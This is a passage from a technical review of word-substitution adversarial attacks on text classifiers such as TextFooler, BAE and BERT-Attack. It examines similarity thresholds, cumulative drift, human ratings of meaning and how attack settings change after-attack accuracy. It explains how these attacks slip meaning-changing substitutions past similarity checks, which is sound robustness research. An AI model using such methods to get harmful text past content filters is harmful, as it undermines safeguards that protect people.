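A smaller distance therefore always means a higher cosine, so both measures rank a word's neighbours in the same order. Converting a distance limit to a cosine limit depends on whether the limit applies to the distance or to its square. If the distance can be at most 0.5, its square can be at most 0.25, so the cosine must be at least 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. If the squared distance can be at most 0.5, the cosine must be at least 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

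The literature contains both versions of the limit. Alzantot and colleagues describe a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.5, which corresponds to a minimum cosine of 0.875. Morris and colleagues give the attack's minimum cosine as 0.75, and Chiang and Lee list the equivalent squared-error limit of 0.5. Both values are stricter than TextFooler's, so TextFooler is the more lenient attack either way. But "0.5" in a description of an attack could mean a minimum cosine of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, depending on the measure used.

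### The sentence-level threshold

A replacement can be close to the original word and still be wrong for its sentence, so several attacks also compare the original text with the altered one. TextFooler does this with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

TextAttack's version of TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to encode a 15-word window, made up of the replaced word and seven words on each side, rather than the whole text. In an IMDB review of average length (215 words), one replacement changes 0.5% of the text but 6.7% of the window, so the window makes the similarity score more sensitive to each replacement. Chiang and Lee confirmed that the same replacements get higher scores when USE encodes the whole text, so a threshold of 0.9 is stricter with a window.

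The same program skips the check for texts shorter than the window. This matters for the short reviews in MR and perhaps even more for the hypotheses in SNLI, which average 8 words. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-level check, the average similarity between original and altered texts fell from 0.65 to 0.58 on MR but only from 0.45 to 0.44 on SNLI. They suggest that USE is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts. Another possible explanation is that their own program also skipped the check for short hypotheses, so removing it changed little.

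The value of TextFooler's sentence-level threshold takes some untangling, because it comes from a programming mistake. According to the comments in TextAttack, the original program calculated similarity on the angular scale but left out the division by π, and it required a score of at least 0.5. The largest angle it allowed was therefore 0.5 radians, or 28.6°, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.878. On the correct angular scale this is

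1 − arccos(0.878)/π = 0.841

Papers give the threshold as either 0.878, which is a cosine, or 0.841, which is an angular similarity. Both correspond to an angle of 28.6°, but reading 0.841 as a cosine would raise the limit to 32.8°. Leaving out the division by π made the attack much stricter than a correct program with the same minimum of 0.5. The correct program would have allowed angles up to 90°, or a cosine of zero, which is a very weak limit.

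BAE's threshold may have a similar history. Hauser et al. and Chiang and Lee both list it as a cosine of 0.936, but this number equals 1 − 0.2/π, so it may originally have been an angular similarity. In that case the equivalent cosine would be 0.980.

### The limits of six attacks

The table below includes TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built after asking people which replacements preserve meaning. "Previous version" means the text just before the latest replacement.

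| Attack | Word-level threshold (cosine) | Sentence-level threshold (cosine) | Text for comparison | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 0.875 or 0.75, depending on the source | None | None | Language model; at most 20% of words on IMDB, 25% on SNLI |
| PWWS | None | None | None | None |
| TextFooler | 0.5 (0.7 in the paper) | 0.878, USE | Previous version, 15-word window | Part of speech |
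| BERT-Attack | None | 0.2, USE (higher on some datasets) | Original, whole text | At most 40% of words |
| BAE | None | 0.936, USE | Previous version, 15-word window | Part of speech |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98, BERT sentence encoder | Original, 15-word window | Part of speech; grammar checker |

BERT-Attack's similarity threshold of 0.2 is almost as permissive as no threshold, since it allows an angle of 78.5° between the embeddings of the two texts. Chiang and Lee report that the threshold varies by dataset and is at most 0.7. BERT-Attack does have the advantage of comparing the altered text with the original.

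TFAdjusted's limit of 0.98 cannot be compared directly with BAE's 0.936 because the two numbers come from different encoders. For TFAdjusted, Morris and colleagues used a version of BERT that its developers had trained first on sentence-inference data and then on pairs of sentences with human similarity ratings. Chiang and Lee list this encoder as USE, but Morris and colleagues state in their appendix that it was BERT. No formula converts scores from one encoder to another, because each encoder produces different vectors. A cosine can be converted to an angle only because both describe the same pair of vectors. Finding out how the two encoders' scores correspond would require running both on the same pairs of texts.

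The same caution applies to other attacks that Chiang and Lee list. A2T (2021) requires a similarity of 0.8 at the word level and 0.9 at the sentence level, using a smaller relative of BERT as its encoder. CLARE (2021) has only a sentence-level threshold, 0.7 with USE. The difference between 0.9 and 0.7 doesn't by itself show how much more A2T restricts its replacements.

### Drift away from the original text

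Jin and colleagues describe TextFooler as comparing each altered text with the original, but their pseudocode compares each new version with the previous altered version and accepts the replacement if those two are similar enough. It uses the original text only at the end, when several candidates change the prediction and the attack picks the one most similar to the original. No candidate is rejected at that stage for differing too much from the original.

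TextAttack's implementation of TextFooler compares each new text with the previous version, and Hauser and colleagues describe the same comparison. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original text, which matches the TextFooler paper's prose but not its pseudocode.

The consequence is that small permitted steps can add up to a large change. Suppose that an attack makes two replacements in a short text and encodes the same 15 words each time. The first replacement can turn the text's vector by up to 28.6°. The second can turn it by another 28.6° from its new position. If both turns go in the same direction, the final vector lies 57.2° from the original, and its cosine with the original is

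cos(2θ) = 2 cos²θ − 1 = 2 × 0.878² − 1 = 0.54

A third step of the same size would lower the cosine to 0.07. This is the worst case, in which every replacement pushes the vector in the same direction. If each step instead goes at right angles to the path from the original, the cosines multiply, giving 0.77 after two steps and 0.52 after five. Even then, the similarity ends up well below the attack's nominal limit of 0.878.

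In longer texts, the window moves with the replaced word, so the angles don't add up as neatly. The underlying problem remains because both texts the attack compares contain the earlier replacements. Even if the attack has already replaced six of the 15 words in a window, the next check measures only the effect of the seventh.

Jin and colleagues report that finished attacks on BERT have average similarities of 0.86 on IMDB, 0.74 on Yelp, 0.65 on MR and 0.57 on AG News. These averages are consistent with drift, since they would be impossible if every altered text had to have a cosine of at least 0.878 with the whole original. Drift is probably not the only cause, because the windows and the exemption for short texts also let changes through. When Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare with the original instead, its success rate fell sharply.

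The genetic attack has a similar problem with individual words. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out that the attack looks up neighbours of the words in the current altered text and can replace the same position more than once, so it might replace a word with a neighbour, then replace that neighbour with one of its own. If each step requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.875, the similarity between the original word and the final one can fall to 0.53 after two steps. If the minimum is 0.75, it can fall to 0.13.

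A chain of permitted replacements can link words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped all words connected by such chains, 19,122 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An attack makes a limited number of replacements and may never reach the end of such a chain. Still, limiting each step does not guarantee a limit on the total change, even in a space that counter-fitting has adjusted to keep antonyms apart.

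Jia and colleagues wanted to train models that would provably withstand every permitted combination of replacements, which required a fixed list of permitted replacements. They defined this list for each word from the original sentence and did not allow a word to be replaced more than once. TextFooler also visits each position only once, so its word-level threshold always applies to the original word, and its drift occurs at the sentence level.

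### Grammar, fluency and BERTScore

Neither similarity threshold guarantees a grammatical sentence, so attacks add other filters. TextFooler filters substitutes by part of speech, but TextAttack's version allows nouns and verbs to replace each other. Such leniency probably explains an example from Jin and colleagues, in which "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

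TextFooler never replaces words on its stop-word list, which also protects meaning to some extent. The list includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't simply remove a negation. But it doesn't include "hardly", and in an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive.

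For TFAdjusted, Morris and colleagues added LanguageTool, a free grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules, and rejected any replacement that introduced a new error. LanguageTool had found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. But it misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form, and LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per item.

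The genetic attack's language-model filter keeps the best four of eight candidates even when all eight are bad. Jia and colleagues instead limit how far a replacement may lower the probability that a language model gives the text, so the filter can reject every candidate. Both filters measure fluency rather than meaning.

BERTScore is an alternative to comparing two sentence vectors. It takes a separate vector from BERT for each word piece, matches each piece with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the cosines of the matches. Since BERT's vectors depend on context, the same word can get different vectors in different sentences. But in a long text, one poor match barely lowers the average. If 19 of 20 pieces match perfectly and the replaced one scores 0.5, the result is 0.975.

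Berger and colleagues followed an earlier benchmark in requiring a BERTScore of at least 0.9, a word-level threshold of 0.9 and the same part of speech. They found that repeatedly choosing at random among the permitted words worked about as well as several more elaborate searches, and concluded that the limits were too strict for useful research on search methods. This conclusion is reasonable for comparing searches, since an attack with two or three candidates per word has little to search through, but it doesn't establish whether the few words that pass such limits preserve the meaning.

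## Whether a high similarity score means the same meaning

Several groups have asked people whether texts that pass an attack's similarity limits keep their original meaning. For TextFooler, the share that did ranges from nearly all to less than half, depending largely on what the raters had to judge.

### Human ratings of meaning

The most favourable ratings come from the paper that introduced TextFooler. Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers compare 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI with their originals. The judges scored each pair 1 for "similar", 0.5 for "ambiguous" or 0 for "dissimilar". The scores averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI, and Jin and colleagues concluded that readers perceive little difference.

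Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate a more demanding statement: "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." The workers saw both texts side by side, with the differing characters highlighted, and answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ten workers rated each example, with 100 examples for each attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as the minimum average for an altered text. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

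The workers often disagreed with one another. For a typical pair, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

Hauser and colleagues looked at individual replacements instead of whole texts. For each of four attacks, they showed workers 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 replacements in a short stretch of text, with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

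| Attack | Average, word pair alone | Rated above 5 | Average, in context | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

With 100 replacements in each group, a figure like 24% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so TextFooler did equally well with and without context. The average rating for PWWS dropped by more than a point when workers saw the surrounding words. This fits the finding that most of its replacements are synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word, which can look fine until someone reads the sentence. BAE received the lowest ratings even though its sentence-level threshold is the strictest of the four, probably because it has no word-level threshold. Hauser and colleagues used the ratings in context to estimate that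 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid, a figure that also depends on how many words each attack changes.

The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), recruited 378 people to judge the output of nine attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews. Participants saw each altered text beside its original and rated whether it preserved the meaning, with 1 for "no", 2 for "somehow", 3 for "almost" and 4 for "yes". The average rating was 2.11. TextFooler scored 2.47 and BAE 1.7.

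The revised genetic attack by Jia and colleagues got the best score, 2.67. This reverses the order that Morris and colleagues found, in which the original genetic attack did worse than TextFooler despite its stricter word-level limit. They suspected that TextFooler benefited from its sentence-level check. The original attack may also have drifted in meaning by replacing the same word more than once, which the revised attack never does. The revised attack also has a different language-model filter, so it isn't clear which change helped.

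### Why the ratings differ so much

The gap is clearest on MR, where two of the studies rated TextFooler's output. Morris and colleagues report an average of 3.37 on a 1-to-5 scale, which converts to (3.37 − 1)/4 = 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.91 from Jin and colleagues.

Morris and colleagues see a problem with the word "similar", because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, whether or not they mean the same thing. For example, "the soup was hot" and "the soup was cold" would count as similar. They warn that the crowdsourcing platform's ready-made form for rating "semantic similarity" makes word-substitution attacks look better than they are, but they give no figures for the effect.

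How the texts are displayed also affects workers' judgments. Hauser and colleagues point out that workers who compare two long documents with a few differing words won't check the details and will probably say that the documents match. Highlighting the differing words makes workers judge the change itself.

Workers can misunderstand even a well-worded question. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a warning with an example, mixed in pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance", and rejected workers who got those pairs wrong. Morris and colleagues later recommended such test pairs but had not used them, so some of their ratings may come from people who misunderstood the task.

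The wording of the question can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) asked five people with native or near-native English whether two texts had a "similar meaning", and told them to ignore typos and grammar. That is about as lenient as the question in the TextFooler paper. The annotators used a scale from 1 to 4, and a pair passed if its average was at least 2.5, the midpoint. The paper's figures imply that only 43% of TextFooler's pairs from the same collection of film-review sentences passed. By contrast, with the TextFooler paper's average of 0.91 from two judges, at most 12% of pairs could have scored below the midpoint.

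The two studies' different classifiers and samples seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. The ratings in the TextFooler paper look like the outlier, since they come from two people and every later group found much lower agreement.

### How the ratings became thresholds

Morris and colleagues used ratings to choose the similarity limits for TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler. They first set the limit for words. Workers judged whether replacing one word with another would, in general, preserve the meaning of a sentence. The researchers grouped the word pairs by cosine similarity in steps of 0.02, compared the groups' average ratings, and chose a threshold of 0.9.

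They kept that limit in place while choosing the sentence-level threshold. They ran the attack with minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts at every setting. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. The average ratings before and after tightening were:

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
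|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Tightening the limits clearly helped, though the Yelp result was still just below the target of 4. The 0.98 limit is specific to TFAdjusted's BERT encoder and to texts whose replacement words had already passed the 0.9 limit on word similarity.

Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds discard acceptable replacements with lower scores. They plotted the share of replacements that workers accepted against the cosine similarity of the words, and separately against the USE score. The share rose with both, so the scores are related to meaning, but workers also accepted some replacements with lower scores. For example, if workers accepted 30 of 100 replacements with a cosine near 0.7, the group's average rating would be poor, but a limit of 0.9 would exclude all 100, including the 30 that would have been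 fair tests of the classifier.

How strict the similarity limit should be depends on the purpose of the attack. An attack that runs automatically, with no one checking its output, needs a strict limit, even though it will then miss some real weaknesses. If the goal is to find as many real weaknesses as possible, the limit can be looser, provided people then remove the bad examples. A loose limit without that check is the worst choice, because the search tends to pick unsuitable words.

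### What the word-level threshold filters out

Choosing a threshold would be easy if good and bad replacements had clearly different scores. Chiang and Lee tested whether they do, using words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items. They collected right-sense synonyms for these words from WordNet, along with several kinds of unsuitable words. They then measured how well the cosine similarity between counter-fitted vectors separates the right-sense synonyms from each unsuitable kind.

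Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over every possible threshold. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of all right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area equals 1 if some threshold perfectly separates right-sense synonyms from the other words, and about 0.5 if the filter scores words at random and the two groups are equally common.

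In a toy example, two synonyms with the right sense have cosines of 0.80 and 0.60, and two inflected forms of the original word have cosines of 0.95 and 0.85. A threshold low enough to accept the first synonym also accepts both inflected forms, so precision is 1/3. Lowering the threshold to accept the second synonym raises precision to 2/4. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average of these two values, 0.42.

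| Kind of word to separate from right-sense synonyms | Area |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in a wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Antonyms are almost no problem, because counter-fitting is designed to push them apart. However, the figure may slightly overstate how well the method works. Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, and counter-fitting also used a list of WordNet antonyms, so the test probably includes pairs that the vectors had already been trained to separate.

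The result for wrong-sense synonyms is only somewhat better than guessing. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so no threshold on cosine similarity can account for context.

The test leaves out the roughly 91% of TextFooler's replacements that are not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word. Random words are a poor substitute for them because TextFooler chooses among near neighbours, which are harder to reject.

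The score of 0.433 for other forms of the same word is worse than guessing. Inflected forms such as "votes" and "voted" tend to have higher cosine similarity than true synonyms, so a stricter threshold removes synonyms first. Chiang and Lee found this effect in attacks on BERT on AG News, where 43% of TFAdjusted's replacements were other forms of the original word, compared with 5% of TextFooler's. For example, "Recall Vote" in one headline became "Recall Voted", and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed".

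The share of right-sense synonyms also rose under the stricter limits, from 0.8% to 4.3%, but their number fell from 399 in TextFooler's successful attacks to 53 in TFAdjusted's. This drop supports the objection that strict thresholds reject good replacements along with bad ones.

These inflected forms may help explain why TFAdjusted did so well with human raters. "Voted" in place of "vote" is ungrammatical, but readers still understand the headline, and the raters were judging meaning. TFAdjusted's grammar checker, LanguageTool, misses most such errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar problem across their nine attacks. LanguageTool reported errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants who saw the originals said 40.6% contained new ones.

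### What sentence encoders miss

To test the sentence-level check, Chiang and Lee took AG News items that TextFooler had attacked. They replaced one to ten of the attacked words in each item, using only one kind of replacement at a time, and compared the result with the original text with USE and the same 15-word window as TextFooler.

USE gave antonym replacements almost the same scores as synonym replacements. It also scored synonyms alike whether or not they matched the original word's sense in context. Inflected forms scored highest. Replacing words with random common ones lowered the similarity more, but the average still stayed above roughly 0.80. The scores for the different kinds of replacement overlapped so much that no single threshold could separate them.

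USE is still a decent encoder. Its scores correlate at 0.78 with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs. Shared words are good evidence of shared meaning in ordinary sentence pairs, but a word-substitution attack keeps most of the words even when it changes the meaning, so the overlap is no longer useful evidence. Chiang and Lee note that most encoders have not been trained to tell apart sentences with high word overlap.

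Herel and colleagues attribute the high similarity scores between antonyms to training tasks in which a model predicts text from its surroundings, and this is also why opposites are close together in ordinary word vectors. USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a cosine similarity of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty" instead gives 0.89, so by this measure "bad" is a slightly better replacement for "good" than "tasty".

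Chiang and Lee also tested two smaller relatives of BERT trained on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. On average, both separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did. The relative of BERT used in the attack A2T still didn't separate right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms well. Two stronger general-purpose encoders, one of them trained on a billion text pairs, had mostly the same problems as USE. The type of training seems to matter more than the amount. The encoder in TFAdjusted was also trained on human similarity ratings, so it may separate antonyms from synonyms better than USE does, but Chiang and Lee did not test it.

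### Attacks on the similarity models

An encoder that misses some changes of meaning on average may miss far worse ones when a search targets them. Morris (2020) ran such a search in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, a term for texts that fool the similarity model instead of the classifier. If an attack changes a text's meaning and the encoder still gives it a high similarity score, the classifier's new prediction may be correct. The usual scoring then attributes the encoder's error to the classifier.

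The attack replaces words with their WordNet antonyms and succeeds if it changes at least three words while keeping the similarity above a chosen threshold. A language model filters out antonyms that are too unlikely in their context. In one review, "may please those who love movies" became "may displease those who hate movies", and "young science fiction fans" became old ones, with a USE similarity of 0.92. With the minimum set at two words, the attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", with a similarity of 0.93. Both pairs would pass TextFooler's limit of 0.878 if TextFooler compared the full texts.

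Morris then compared USE with BERTScore, which matches texts word piece by word piece. For each threshold, he counted how often an ordinary synonym attack fooled a classifier within the limit and how often the antonym attack fooled the similarity model. A good similarity model should accept many of the synonym attacks before it accepts many of the antonym attacks. He summarised this as a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. USE scored higher than BERTScore in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset, with scores between 0.38 and 0.73, compared with 0.29 to 0.59 for BERTScore.

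Whether USE or BERTScore did better on fixed sets of sentence pairs depended on the set. Morris measured how well each model separates paraphrases from other pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On PAWS, a dataset whose non-paraphrases deliberately share most of their words, USE scored 0.61 and BERTScore 0.66. On SNLI sentences altered by swapping in synonyms or antonyms, USE scored 0.64 and BERTScore 0.71. USE scored higher only on ordinary question pairs from Quora, with 0.83 to BERTScore's 0.76. He suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones. That would fit his attack, which had to change at least three words.

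The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at any given threshold, and Morris concluded that most adversarial examples are probably real errors by the classifier. The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It counts every success of the synonym attack as real, with no human check, even though the replacements came from WordNet, the source of most of PWWS's wrong-sense synonyms. Many words also have no listed antonym, which makes the antonym attack harder regardless of the encoder. The examples do show that a USE score can be high even when the meaning is reversed, but the human ratings are a better guide to how often this happens in practice.

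### An encoder built from classifiers

Herel and colleagues tried to fix the encoder instead of raising the threshold. Their Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE) runs a text through seven small classifiers, each trained on a different labelled dataset, and averages the vectors they produce. A classifier trained to separate good reviews from bad ones must put "good" and "bad" far apart. SPE gives the "good" and "bad" sentences a cosine similarity of 0.63 and the "good" and "tasty" sentences 0.95, which is also SPE's usual threshold.

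They ran TextFooler with USE and with SPE against classifiers based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Their five annotators rated up to 100 results for each combination. The table gives the attack success rate before and after removing texts the annotators rejected.

| Dataset | USE: before | USE: after | SPE: before | SPE: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
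| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

With USE on Yelp, the annotators rejected 92% of the apparent successes (1 − 7.2/90.5), more than the "up to 70%" in the paper's summary. SPE did better on all four datasets, by the widest margin on Yelp.

That margin is less impressive than it looks, because one of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews and another on film-review sentences. In effect, the attack has to fool the target model without changing the output of other sentiment classifiers. This is a sensible way to stop a replacement from reversing a review's verdict, but it does much less to ensure that the rest of the meaning survives. The 0.95 for a "tasty" movie suggests that SPE mostly measures whether a word is praise. The gains on the two tweet datasets are better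 evidence that the idea extends beyond reviews, since none of the seven classifiers was trained to detect hate speech or offensive language.

### Same meaning and same correct label

SPE blurs the distinction between preserving a text's meaning and preserving its correct label. An altered text that meets one requirement usually meets the other, but it can fail either one alone.

Changing "kid" to "girl" in the entailment example changes both the meaning and the correct label, while changing "why" to "wherefore" changes only the label in the task that sorts modern from Early Modern English. In practice, it is far more common for only the meaning to change. Morris and colleagues print a lukewarm film review in which TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". The phrase no longer makes sense, but the reviewer still calls the film "only partly satisfying", so the correct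 label is still negative and BERT's new answer, positive, is wrong.

Human judgments have been more favorable to these attacks when judges were asked for labels. In the TextFooler paper, people gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. The lower figure for SNLI would make sense if small shifts of meaning matter more in entailment, but with 100 sentences per dataset, the difference could be due to chance.

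Dyrmishi and colleagues collected labels on a larger scale. Participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts the correct label, and the researchers describe the other 28.1% as texts that people would put in a different class. But participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 points of the error. The attacks also differed greatly:

| Attack | Correct label from people | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
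|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Revised genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |

People gave BAE's altered texts their original labels only slightly more often than chance would predict, so in many of its successful attacks on a sentiment classifier, the classifier's new answer was probably correct. TextFooler's texts kept their labels about as well as unaltered ones, with no statistically significant difference, but their score for preserving meaning was about midway between "somehow" and "almost".

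A defender of TextFooler can fairly say that a sentiment classifier has a real weakness if it fails at its only job on texts whose sentiment people can still recognise. But this is a weaker claim than the usual one, that the classifier changes its answer although the meaning stays the same. Participants also had to choose between positive and negative, so someone reading a garbled review could guess from the remaining words. And this defence works only for sentiment, the one task in this study. Someone who wants to get a threat or a false news story past a filter needs readers to understand the message, not just guess its category.

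### Language models as judges of meaning

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. The obvious test is to compare its judgments with people's, but people agree only moderately with each other. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a paper on rewriting false claims so that misinformation detectors miss them, reports that annotators agreed perfectly on whether a rewritten claim was coherent, but their agreement was only 0.61 on whether it was equivalent to the original.

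That figure is a kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 82% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64. *CAMOUFLAGE* uses a version of kappa for more than two people.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared how two people and a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, judged semantic equivalence in 150 randomly chosen examples. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. So the model, though small by 2026 standards, agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. A stronger model could hardly score much higher on this test, because the human labels are inconsistent.

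A related method checks whether each text entails the other and, if so, treats them as having the same meaning. This would catch the "kid" and "girl" case, since a running girl is a running kid but a running kid need not be a girl. *D-Judge* (2026), which concerns rewriting a chatbot's answers to disrupt attempts to misuse it, compares such a check with embedding similarity on 100 rewritten answers. The entailment check matched human labels better on every measure, and people agreed with 90% of the rewrites it accepted. However, they judged whether the rewrite gave the same amount of usable information, which is narrower than whether it had the same meaning. Entailment models are also among the easiest targets for word substitution. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on the entailment dataset SNLI to 4%, so an attack that used such a model as its filter might find substitutions that fool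 both the filter and the target model.

Judges can also be too lenient with texts that have barely changed. The evaluation in *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewords texts automatically, used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to judge 313 pairs and also measured edit distance. A "same meaning" verdict is weak evidence when two texts are nearly identical, because the judge may be approving them without comparing their meanings. Word-substitution attacks produce nearly identical texts by design, so measuring edit distance does little to guard against this error. Antonym swaps like Morris's would be a better test, since the right answer is known and the texts differ by only a few words.

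Good agreement on a random sample also doesn't show how reliable a judge would be inside an attack. An attack that can query the judge thousands of times keeps trying words until one causes the classifier to make a mistake and passes the judge, so even rare mistakes by the judge can make up a large share of the examples the attack produces.

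## How accuracy after attack changes with the similarity threshold

Running the same attack against the same classifier at several similarity thresholds isolates the threshold's effect on after-attack accuracy. In such experiments, BERT's after-attack accuracy on news items ranges from about 11% to 87%. TextFooler's sentence-level threshold, however, has hardly any effect.

### Removing TextFooler's sentence-level check

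Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT with and without the check:

| Dataset | Accuracy left, with check | Accuracy left, without | Words changed, with check | Words changed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 6.2% | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.2% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 3.6% | 18.5% | 18.3% |
| MNLI | 9.6% | 7.9% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

Removing the similarity check raised the attack success rate on MR from 86.6% to 92.8%, and the other datasets changed less. TextFooler also replaced fewer words without the check, about nine in an average IMDB review instead of thirteen. The check rarely stops the attack because, when it rejects the most damaging candidate for a word, TextFooler can use a weaker one and replace more words elsewhere in the text.

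Hauser and colleagues found similar results with their own BERT classifiers. Removing the similarity check raised TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 88.79% on AG News and from 90.47% to 91.40% on Yelp.

The main reason is probably that TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one, so the check measures the effect of only one replacement. A single new word in a 15-word window rarely lowers the score by much. *ProTransformer* (2024), a paper on making language models more robust, supports this with a test on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, using texts from AG News. After-attack accuracy was 18.0% at sentence-level thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then 18.1% at 0.8 and 21.9% at 0.85. Accuracy barely changed between 0.2 and 0.8, so very few of the replacements the attack would otherwise make can score below 0.8.

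Chiang and Lee found that USE scores antonyms and synonyms almost the same, so a stricter check wouldn't necessarily reject the replacements that change a sentence's meaning.

### Raising the word-level threshold

The word-level threshold has a much larger effect. *ProTransformer* also varied it for ALBERT on AG News, keeping the sentence-level check at its usual setting. Clean accuracy was 93.0%.

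| Word-level threshold | Attack success rate | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.3% | 12.7% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 20.6% |
| 0.7 | 56.9% | 40.1% |
| 0.9 | 15.1% | 79.0% |

Accuracy after attack rises slowly, then steeply, as the similarity threshold increases. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 8 points, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 39. Published attacks mostly use thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, where the choice affects accuracy most. The TextFooler paper gives its threshold as 0.7, but the released program uses 0.5, and in this test accuracy is about 20 points higher at 0.7 than at 0.5.

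The same paper reports a similar pattern in a smaller test of DistilBERT on RTE, a two-class entailment dataset. Accuracy under TextFooler was 4.0% at a cosine threshold of 0.5, 5.1% at 0.6, 7.9% at 0.7 and 18.1% at 0.8. The classifier's accuracy before the attack was only 62.5%, where guessing gives about 50%, so these results are weaker evidence about good classifiers than the ALBERT results.

Accuracy after attack changes so steeply with the threshold that an attack's name alone doesn't specify the test. *Adapters Mixup* (2024), a paper on defending classifiers, reports results for "TextFooler" with a word-level threshold of 0.85. Judging by the ALBERT figures, raising the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.85 could easily double or triple a classifier's accuracy after attack. A reader comparing these results with another paper's could mistake the effect of the stricter threshold for a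 better defence.

### Measuring similarity against the original text

Hauser and colleagues varied both thresholds and changed the sentence-level check so that it always compares the altered text with the original. The table gives their results for undefended BERT. The accuracies are approximate because they are calculated from the success rates and the clean accuracies, which are 94.57% on AG News and 97.31% on Yelp. The Yelp reviews all had fewer than 80 words.

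| Word-level threshold | Sentence-level threshold (USE) | AG News: success | AG News: accuracy left | Yelp: success | Yelp: accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.79% | 11% | 91.40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, previous version (standard TextFooler) | 84.99% | 14% | 90.47% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, original text | 24.95% | 71% | 49.22% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, original text | 22.52% | 73% | 42.59% | 56% |
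| 0.7 | 0.90, original text | 11.63% | 84% | 25.18% | 73% |
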